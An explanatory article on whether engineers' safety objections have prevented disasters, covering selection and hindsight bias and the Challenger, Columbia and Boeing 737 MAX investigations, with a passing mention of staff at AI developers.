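# Whether engineers' internal dissent has prevented failures in safety-critical industries

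## What it means for an objection to prevent a failure

Internal dissent is a safety objection that an employee, or a contractor's employee, raises with the people making a decision. It is a routine part of work in safety-critical industries such as aviation, space flight, chemicals and drugs, where a bad decision can kill people. For example, an engineer who thinks a seal will leak in the cold tells a manager, who must then decide whether to change the plan. Public interest in the subject comes mostly from disasters that happened after someone's objection failed to stop them. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models now have a practical interest in it too, because some of them want to hold their employers to published promises about tests, limits or pauses.

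Psychologists use the term "safety voice" for a wider class of behaviour than internal dissent. Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood (2025), in *Safety voice concept clean-up*, reviewed 86 empirical studies of safety voice and took the term to cover informal talk, formal reports and whistleblowing. Internal dissent excludes outside escalation, which means taking the objection to a regulator, a court, a legislature or the press.

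An objection counts as heeded when decision-makers afterwards change the decision, delay it or attach conditions to it. A heeded objection prevents a failure only if they would otherwise have gone ahead and the failure would then have occurred. Nobody can observe either of these directly, because both concern events that never happened. For example, a launch that engineers got postponed might have been delayed by weather anyway, or might have gone well.

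### From concern to changed decision

An objection prevents a failure only if five things happen in order. Someone sees the hazard, that person says so, the message reaches whoever decides, the argument persuades the decider or a rule requires them to act on it, and the resulting change removes the hazard. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, dissent would remove only about one in three real hazards (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

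When nobody speaks up, an observer can't tell whether people missed the hazard or saw it and kept quiet. *Walking the Plank*, a paper on how to study speaking up by experiment, distinguishes "safety silence", in which people hold back a concern, from "unconcerned silence", in which they have none. Better tests and analysis help people who haven't noticed a hazard, while those who have noticed but keep quiet may need protection from dismissal, demotion or other retaliation for objecting.

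Many people also express their concerns only indirectly. In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined 45 transcripts of conversations among pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff before crashes and near misses (events that could have been disasters but did no serious harm). They found 172 warnings or requests for action, some of them only hints. Before an Air New Zealand flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the first officer asked where the mountain was in relation to the aircraft, but did not say that he feared hitting it.

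A clear warning may still go to someone who cannot act on it. In 2018 the crew of a WestJet airliner in Canada saw a tractor pushing another aircraft towards them and called for it to stop. The controller had to relay the message to the tractor driver, who did not stop quickly enough, and the aircraft collided. In a large company a warning passes through more people, and each manager who receives it can soften it or delay it until the decision has been made.

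Pandolfo and colleagues sort responses to a warning by whether the listener engages with it. Listeners who engage act on the warning, decline it for a reason, ask questions, or work out with the speaker what is wrong. Those who do not engage dismiss the warning, or pretend to listen and carry on. Open dismissal was rare in the transcripts, but on a cargo flight in 1993 two crew members warned of a stall, the captain told them to back off, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Declining a warning, unlike dismissing it, can be good listening, because the speaker is sometimes wrong. If a junior doctor proposes a mistaken diagnosis, a colleague who listens well will disagree.

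An attentive answer to a concern can still leave the danger in place. In 2017, the crew of Air Canada flight 759 reported lights on the runway as they came in to land and asked whether they were cleared. The controller checked and correctly told them that nobody else was on the runway, but they had lined up with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting. A pilot in one of those aircraft exclaimed over the open radio channel that they were heading for the taxiway, and the controller ordered them to abort the landing. The pilot who gave this decisive warning worked for another airline, so it was not internal dissent in the strict sense, but the crew's question shows how a concern can get through four steps and fail at the last.

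Flight crews have seconds to act and a short chain of command, whereas an engineering dispute may run for months through many offices. The transcripts therefore help identify how a warning can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. The researchers also sampled fatal crashes, accidents with damage only, and incidents without harm separately, so the mix of outcomes reflects how they chose their samples.

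### Four possible records, and the one that investigators study

An objection can be heeded or overruled, and the hazard behind it can be real or not. Each combination leaves a different trace.

| | Hazard real | Hazard not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Objection heeded** | A prevented disaster. It leaves a delay or a repair, and people may go on disputing whether either was necessary. | A needless delay, which can look exactly like a prevented disaster. |
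| **Objection overruled** | A disaster or a near miss. After a disaster, investigators gather the memos and question the witnesses. | Nothing happens, and people forget the objection. |

Official inquiries mostly concern the lower left cell, because disasters that did not happen leave no wreckage and prompt no government commissions. People have little reason to remember an engineer who worried about a valve that then worked for thirty years. Cases are also easy to misclassify, because a real hazard does not cause harm every time. If managers overrule a sound objection and nothing goes wrong, they will probably count it as a false alarm and listen less the next time.

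Anyone who starts from disasters and works backwards will therefore find many ignored warnings. Paul and colleagues open their review with a list of catastrophes to which they say ignoring safety voice contributed, including the shuttle losses, Bhopal, the Grenfell Tower fire and the Boeing 737 MAX. The list is a fair reason to study the subject, but because it includes only catastrophes, it cannot show how often organizations ignore warnings or how often the warnings they ignore are right.

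Hindsight bias is a further difficulty, because people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Subjects read a short account of an event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The effect appeared in all 24 comparisons, and on average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds subjects gave it. It also changed which facts seemed to matter, which is a bigger problem for anyone reading old memos. After an explosion, the one memo about the valve stands out, although when it was written it was among many others about things that turned out to be fine.

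The strength of hindsight bias is somewhat uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The effect can still be large when people judge blame. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those deciding in advance wanted the operator, while 56.9% of those judging after a flood whether the city had been negligent thought it should have hired one. A judge's instruction to beware of hindsight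 made no significant difference.

### An invented example

Selection would mislead even a reader with no hindsight bias, as simple arithmetic shows. The company and numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 risky decisions, of which 990 are sound and 10 would end in disaster if nobody intervened. Its engineers object to 9 of the 10 bad decisions, but also to 198 of the sound ones, or one in five. Only 9 of their 207 objections, or 4.3%, are right, so a manager who complains that their objections are nearly always wrong is correct.

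If managers cannot tell correct objections from mistaken ones and heed two thirds of each, they heed 6 of the 9 correct objections and 132 of the 198 mistaken ones. Dissent then prevents six of the ten disasters that would otherwise have happened, and two thirds of the nine it could have prevented. The other four happen, three after a warning and one that nobody foresaw. Investigators who study these four correctly report that management had ignored a warning in 75% of the company's disasters, and newspapers wrongly conclude that dissent is useless there.

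The 75% figure also changes little with how often managers listen, which is what people would like it to measure. If the managers had ignored every objection, ten disasters would have followed, nine of them with a warning, and the share would have been 90%. So the inquiry reports would differ by only 15 percentage points, on a handful of cases, between a management that never listens and one that listens two times out of three. The figure also leaves out false alarms. If staff had objected to 891 of the 990 sound decisions, the same 90% rate as for the bad ones, an objection would carry no information about whether a decision was bad. Yet if managers had heeded six of the nine right objections, investigators would still find a warning before three of the four disasters.

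### When to heed an objection that is probably wrong

A 4.3% chance of being right sounds like a reason to overrule. Whether it is depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead ends in failure, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of delay. Delay is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a disaster costs 100 times as much as a delay, the threshold is 1%, and an objection with a 4.3% chance of being right clears it easily. Over all its decisions the invented company would pay for 207 delays and avoid nine disasters worth 900. If a disaster cost only 20 times as much, the threshold would be 5%, and the managers ought to overrule the very same objections.

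American negligence law contains the same inequality. Kamin and Rachlinski quote a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, under which a defendant may be liable if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size.

The formula can be hard to apply because engineers and managers usually disagree about *p*. A company may also count only its own share of *L* and leave out losses to passengers or neighbours, which makes its threshold too high. The calculation above also assumes that a delay fixes the problem. If the repair works only half the time, the benefit halves, though in the example it would still exceed the cost. A cheap test can greatly reduce the cost of acting on objections. If a test cost a tenth as much as a delay and could tell right objections from wrong ones, the company could test all 207 and delay only the nine bad decisions, at a total cost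 of about 30 delays.

Few organizations work out *p* for each dispute. Most set the threshold indirectly, by deciding who has the burden of proof and what happens if they don't meet it. If objectors must show that failure is more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, and every objection in the invented company is rejected, including the nine that are right. That standard would make sense if a disaster were twice as bad as a delay. If those who want to proceed must instead show that the chance of failure is below 1%, the same objection holds up the work until they do.

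The default is whether work goes ahead or stops when people can't agree. It matters most when the evidence is thin and no further test is possible before a deadline. The default can also shift the burden of proof. A company's manual may require the project to demonstrate safety, but if a launch proceeds on schedule unless a senior manager halts it, the doubters in practice have to persuade that manager to stop it. If a step can't formally proceed without an engineer's sign-off, or formal approval, the default is reversed, because the work waits until the engineer agrees. But when a single objection stops everything, people may object for reasons that have little to do with safety, and false alarms become more common.

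### Leaving instead of objecting

Staff who fail to persuade can also quit. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) called these two responses voice and exit, and argued that voice is badly weakened when an organization's most valuable members leave. Hirschman (1974) later added that safety problems tend to prompt voice, and that voice provides rich information while silent exit provides almost none. He had customers in mind, but the same applies to staff, since a company can learn from a memo which seal will leak, but from a resignation only that someone is unhappy. Still, the memo may carry more weight if its writer might quit. *Taking voice seriously*, an article that revisits the book after fifty years, argues that leaders respond to members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but are less responsive to those who can leave only with difficulty.

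### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident investigations offer the most detail. Investigators can often establish who knew what, whom they told and at which step the warning failed. But accident investigations cannot show how often objections prevent failures, for the reasons the invented example illustrates.

Cases in which an objection prevailed show that dissent can work, and sometimes under what conditions. But because no disaster occurred, the claim that the objection prevented one rests on judgment, often the objector's own, unless a later test or a failure elsewhere confirms the hazard. Cases in which managers overruled an objection and no harm followed are a useful check on such claims, but few people record them.

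A formal dissent channel is a written procedure for recording an objection and requiring someone to answer it. Records from these channels come closest to a full count of objections because they include the ones that turned out to be wrong. They omit objections that colleagues settled informally or that staff were afraid to file.

Unlike inquiries, statistical studies can compare many teams, and experiments can assign conditions at random. But disasters are too rare to serve as the outcome, so researchers measure something easier to observe. Pandolfo and colleagues note that most research on listening relies on self-reports. The studies are also hard to combine. A companion review by Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), *Safety listening in organizations*, found 36 different terms and definitions for the response to a safety warning.

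The record of internal dissent at AI developers is short, and much of what outsiders know comes from people who left or from the companies themselves. It can show whether an objection changed a decision or a published commitment, but it is much harder to establish whether the change prevented any harm. Objections that managers quietly accepted are also the least likely to have become public.

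## Space shuttle inquiries: Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold might stop the joint's rubber seals from working. In 2003 a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up while returning to Earth after managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. Both accidents led to long public inquiries, which collected enough testimony and correspondence to trace each objection from person to person.

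### The booster joint

Thiokol shipped each booster by rail in segments, and crews in Florida joined them. A tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two O-rings, rubber loops a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between the metal faces. The second ring backed up the first, and putty shielded both from the burning gas. Thiokol's engineers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the metal faces together, but in a 1977 test the faces bent apart and both rings leaked. Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist who opposed the launch, writes in his essay *Ethical Decisions* that full pressure widened the gap by 0.042 inches.

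A ring therefore had to move across its groove and flatten into a widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and does this more slowly. If the first ring sealed late, gas could blow past it, and by then the gap might be too wide for the second ring to close.

The earliest objections came from NASA's own staff. *The Challenger Accident* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter of NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, describes how two Marshall engineers, John Miller and Leon Ray, asked for a redesign of the booster joint in 1978 and a year later called it "completely unacceptable". Marshall managed the boosters, but its senior people trusted Thiokol, which knew more about solid-fuel rockets and pointed to a run of test firings without leaks. Ray later said he could telephone anyone at Marshall to disagree, but Miller said that when nobody acted on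 a concern, a person in his position did not push the point.

The two engineers won some changes. In late 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one without a reliable backup, and by July 1985 it had ordered 72 steel segments with an added lip to stop the faces bending apart. But it kept flying the old joints while it waited for the new ones.

### How damage became acceptable

After each flight, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and inspected the rings. The original standard allowed no erosion, but the engineers found the first scorched ring in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight. In February 1984 one ring came back with 0.050 inches of its 0.250-inch thickness burned away. Marshall calculated that the next flight could burn away at most 0.090 inches, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, and approved the flight.

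Two flights in 1985 should have shaken this confidence. On the January flight, which followed a cold spell that left the rings at 53°F, soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. In April the first ring of a nozzle joint failed to seal, and the backup burned too. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal ban on flying until someone fixed the problem or showed it to be safe. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, then waived the constraint for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

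Thiokol also tested how well the rubber sprang back. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The company sent Marshall these results in August 1985 and said it had no reason to suspect the first ring would ever fail.

On 31 July Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's engineering management of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". He complained that the seal team had almost no support. Only five of Thiokol's 2,500 engineers worked on the seals full-time. In October the team's manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that others were delaying the team "by every possible means". Tests the team requested in September were still pending in January.

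Thiokol had financial reasons to move slowly. Its contract offered up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, and at most 1% for its safety record. To get extra money from NASA for a redesign, Thiokol would have had to file a change request, which would have meant admitting that its design had failed.

The memos asked for people and equipment, not for NASA to stop flying. Marshall officials said they never saw them. In mid-January 1986, the seal team briefed Thiokol's managers and Marshall on its schedule but did not call the joint too dangerous to fly. Boisjoly did not demand a halt to flights until the eve of the launch, and then only in cold weather, so describing his July memo as an ignored demand to ground the shuttle overstates it.

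### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. The temperature was forecast to fall far below freezing overnight. Ebeling gathered his colleagues in Utah, then rang Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, from the official inquiry under former secretary of state William Rogers, reconstructed the evening from testimony. According to the report, McDonald told colleagues at the plant that the launch temperature should be an engineering decision and not a program management one.

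On a short first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers suggested delaying the launch until at least noon the next day. Two Marshall managers understood them differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell Aldrich.

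The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers went through their charts. Boisjoly described the jet-black soot from the 53°F flight and said cold would slow the O-rings. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that an October flight at 75°F had also let soot through. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The program manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not recommend launching on this advice.

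George Hardy, the most senior Marshall engineer on the call, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the reasoning behind earlier flights. He objected to inventing a temperature limit the night before a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later thought that only the people with him in Florida had heard the remark about April.

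Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but the Thiokol group in Utah muted its line for half an hour. Just before it did, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. McDonald said afterwards that he had meant to point out a danger to the primary O-ring, but Hardy and Thiokol's managers thought he was supporting a launch.

In the Utah room, the senior vice president, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them, Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice presidents, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers.

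At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At least one Marshall engineer, Ben Powers, had told his superior that he agreed completely with Thiokol's original advice. The superior did not pass this on to Hardy, and Powers later said that "you don't override your chain of command".

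McDonald kept arguing in Florida. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that nobody had qualified the whole motor to fly below 40°F, and that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. He later said he had refused to sign the recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature. Such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all these papers. Kilminster signed this one in Utah and faxed it. Whichever account is right, McDonald's refusal could not stop the launch as long as a colleague could sign.

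Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the seals. At 5 a.m., they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was not in the launch decision chain. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, and launch director Gene Thomas testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

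That morning, Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, separately told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because ice on the launch tower might damage the heat shield. Rockwell's executives believed they had advised against launching, but NASA's managers took the statement as a reservation, and the Commission found the wording ambiguous. The ice played no part in the accident.

### Three explanations

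The Rogers Commission blamed a breakdown in communication. It concluded that the people who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it or that its engineers still opposed it, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known. It also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lucas and Thomas testified that the missing information would have changed their position, but they said this after seven people had died. Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have stopped the launch, which Thiokol and Marshall both supported by then.

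Marshall's officials rejected most of this account. They denied pressuring Thiokol and said that hard questioning was normal in any flight review. Mulloy testified that Thiokol's data had not changed the case for flying (*Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*). He and his colleagues also pointed out that Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor, that Thiokol never told them its engineers still objected, and that nobody answered when Reinartz asked for dissent. In their view, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its initial recommendation not to launch.

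Dunar and Waring largely take Marshall's side. They argue that its managers reported little bad news because they sincerely believed the joint was safe, though the historians fault the analysis behind that belief. Mulloy was harsher in 1988, saying that if anyone had made a fatal error, it was in accepting the damage from an April 1985 flight, in which a primary O-ring was completely destroyed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called that gradual acceptance "normalization of deviance" and made it the central idea of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, declared it an acceptable risk under the official procedures, and flew again. Each safe return then became evidence for accepting slightly worse damage next time. Nobody needed to break a rule or hide anything, and by 1986 the people responsible for raising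 the alarm had themselves signed the papers calling the joint safe.

The explanations point to different remedies. If the problem was poor communication, senior managers need to hear about disputes lower down. But if it was normalization, they may hear everything and still approve a launch, because the experts advising them have changed their idea of what is acceptable. The events of 1985 favour Vaughan. In August, Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a history of the damage that the Commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, yet the flights continued. However, the briefing omitted a sentence on how cold affected the rubber, apparently at Marshall's request, so headquarters was not told about the effect that mattered most in January.

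Normalization explains less about the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had stopped treating the damage as routine, at least in the cold, and had persuaded their own vice president. Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching because the burden of proof had changed. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but Lund testified that he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

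Nobody could have proved that the joints would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

### How good was the engineers' evidence?

A safety objection can be right even when the evidence for it is weak. The dispute over temperature centered on two flights. The one at 53°F had the worst soot, and the one at 75°F had some. From those two flights alone, Hardy could reasonably say that O-rings had leaked in both warm and cold weather.

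He could have been answered with data from the flights that had no damage. *Challenger*, Cherry's handout for statistics students, reprints the opening of a 1989 article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, with two graphs of damage against temperature. The first plots only the seven flights with damage to the joints between segments. The points form a rough U, with damage at both ends of the temperature range, and suggest no trend. The second adds the undamaged flights, nearly all of which are at the warm end. By Dunar and Waring's count, only three of the 20 earlier flights at 66°F or above had damage, while all four colder flights did.

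If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a 0.5% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone searching old data after an accident can pick the factor that fits best. But the engineers had singled out cold before the accident, for a physical reason.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to fit a curve relating temperature to O-ring damage, then combined it with an assessment of how that damage could lead to disaster. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic leak was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger launched, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

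Waiting would then have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. Under the rule in the previous section, that is worth doing if losing the shuttle and its crew would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which it clearly would be for a delay of a day or two. Mulloy's worry about April was fair, because a fixed limit of 53°F could have held up launches all winter, but even a delay of months would probably have done less harm than the accident. Even at 60°F, the estimated 2% chance means losing one shuttle in every 50 launches, so it is questionable whether NASA should have flown at all before it had the new joints.

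A serious weakness of these figures is that the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, which was at 53°F. Mulloy had some evidence from that colder range, including two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a laboratory fixture rather than a real joint. The engineers had a simpler argument that did not depend on the curve. They had no flight experience near the forecast temperature, and their bench tests suggested that cold made sealing worse.

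NASA and Thiokol already had all the data the calculation needed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the failure to do it partly to NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes a former head of reliability at NASA as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly, because none of their charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. He drew that graph, with the forecast temperature for Challenger's launch far to the left of every earlier launch, and thought it would have made the danger clear.

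Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two others replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that his graph mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, and that it combines different kinds of damage into one score although the engineers feared that night that gas would blow past a cold ring. They also thought it unfair to blame the people who had argued against the launch for failing to persuade those who insisted on it.

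The reply is right that Tufte's graph does not represent the engineers' argument, which was about how cold rubber behaves. But Hardy and Mulloy had challenged the engineers on the flight record, and a plain list of all the flights by temperature would have answered that challenge. The list might not have changed the decision, because Mulloy and Hardy did not think they needed proof of safety at 29°F, and Thiokol's managers would still have had an anxious customer and a contract to protect.

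### *Columbia*

NASA redesigned the joint and reorganized its safety staff after 1986. But in an article after the accident, *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly complained that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had properly reconsidered how it judged risk. In 1988, NASA invited the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study a shuttle subsystem. She recalled in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that the agency's head of mission safety and several astronauts told her at the time that they were worried about the heat-resistant tiles.

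*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not make out the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, although the design did not allow for any foam loss. After years of safe landings, managers had come to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

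The Board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have tried to take with its telescopes or satellites. The head of the group that reviewed launch film made the first request the day after launch. The other two came on 21 January from the team assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer and one of the team's leaders, e-mailed his engineering manager to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

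Two managers informally asked the Defense Department for the pictures, and the Air Force began looking into the request. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers who needed them. None knew of a formal requirement, so she ended the request without asking the engineers who were assessing the damage. She had told a meeting the day before that she did not think they could do much about damage anyway.

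When Rocha learned that the managers would not ask for pictures, he wrote an e-mail calling their decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he mentioned the safety posters around NASA that told staff to speak up. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to bypass his superiors.

The engineers fell back on a computer model that its developers had tested only on much smaller debris. They concluded, with large uncertainties, that the shuttle could probably land safely. A manager's summary of their work for Ham's team on 24 January omitted most of the uncertainty. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

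The Board concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule required proof that it was safe. They were in one way worse off than Thiokol's engineers, because they needed pictures to show that the damage was serious but had to show that it was serious to get the pictures. Thiokol's engineers also wanted NASA to keep a shuttle on the ground, while Rocha needed managers to act during a flight, and *Columbia* would come down within days if they did nothing.

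The pictures would have been an easy test, worth making even if a hole in the wing was unlikely, but only if someone could have done something about one. Ham doubted that anyone could.

The Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done to save the crew. NASA's engineers assumed that managers had ordered pictures early, followed by a spacewalk to inspect the wing if the pictures left doubt. *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February. Another shuttle, *Atlantis*, was already being prepared for a March launch, and technicians working around the clock might have had it ready by 10 February. *Columbia*'s astronauts would then have crossed to it in spacesuits. The Board called this rescue "challenging but feasible", though the plan allowed for no setbacks and would have sent up a second crew with the same kind of foam on their tank. Alternatively, the astronauts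 could have stuffed the hole in the wing with metal and bags of water, which would freeze, but nobody could say whether this patch would survive re-entry.

So if managers had heeded Rocha, the crew would have had a real chance of survival, though no guarantee of it. The remedy for *Challenger* was much simpler, because waiting for warmer weather needed no new equipment. By the 1989 estimate, waiting would have removed most of the danger from that flight.

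### What two disasters have in common

In both cases, the engineers who objected reached a manager within hours but never reached anyone who could take a fresh view. The managers who turned them down relied on the shuttle's record of safe returns and wanted firm evidence, when the lack of such evidence was why the engineers were worried. The Board devoted a chapter to these parallels, but Vaughan advised the Board and it used her ideas, so it did not discover them independently.

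NASA was capable of stopping a launch for safety. It had already postponed *Challenger*'s last flight four times, and on 27 January managers called off the launch over crosswinds. Nobody had to argue for that decision, because there was a limit for wind at the launch site. There was no comparable limit for the temperature of the seals. Thomas, the launch director, testified that he relied on the written launch criteria and would have waited for 53°F if they had included that figure. Thiokol's engineers might have done more good by getting it into the criteria in the summer of 1985 than by arguing for it in January. Thiokol had discussed the effect of cold with Marshall in February 1985 but had not asked for a limit, because it regarded that winter's weather as exceptionally rare.

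The two cases are still a poor basis for judging how often NASA's engineers were right or how often managers listened to them. *Columbia*'s last flight was the shuttle program's 113th, and 111 of those flights brought their crews home. Neither inquiry counted the objections that engineers had raised before and during those 111 flights.

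## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In each case, false data from a single sensor set off software that pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Several Boeing employees had raised doubts about that software before the aircraft entered service. They raised these doubts in separate e-mails over several years, often as questions to colleagues, whereas Thiokol's engineers had made a joint recommendation to the people deciding on a launch.

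The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of these doubts. The committee investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Staff of its Democratic majority wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

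### How MCAS caused the crashes

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The company put larger engines on an old design, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose.

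The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down needlessly, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the aircraft. On 29 October that crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated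 four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff with 157 people on board.

In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of its flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The Lion Air pilots therefore could not have read about the system there.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA had required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Anyone at Boeing who proposed a new safety feature or wanted to draw attention to an unfamiliar one was therefore putting the goal of avoiding simulator training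 at risk.

### Delegated certification

No American manufacturer may sell a new aircraft until the FAA has certified it. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated part of the work to qualified people in the industry. At Boeing these people were called authorized representatives. They decided on the FAA's behalf whether a design met the regulations, but they were Boeing employees and reported to Boeing supervisors.

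Boeing had to show that the MAX complied with regulations, and the FAA had to confirm it, but Boeing's own employees did much of the confirming. The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

A reform the FAA completed in 2009 also weakened its contact with these employees. Previously, the FAA appointed each engineer, and each had a contact at the agency. Afterwards Boeing appointed them, about 1,500 in all, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 delegated employees. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain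 the integrity" of their decisions, and he thought this check had gone.

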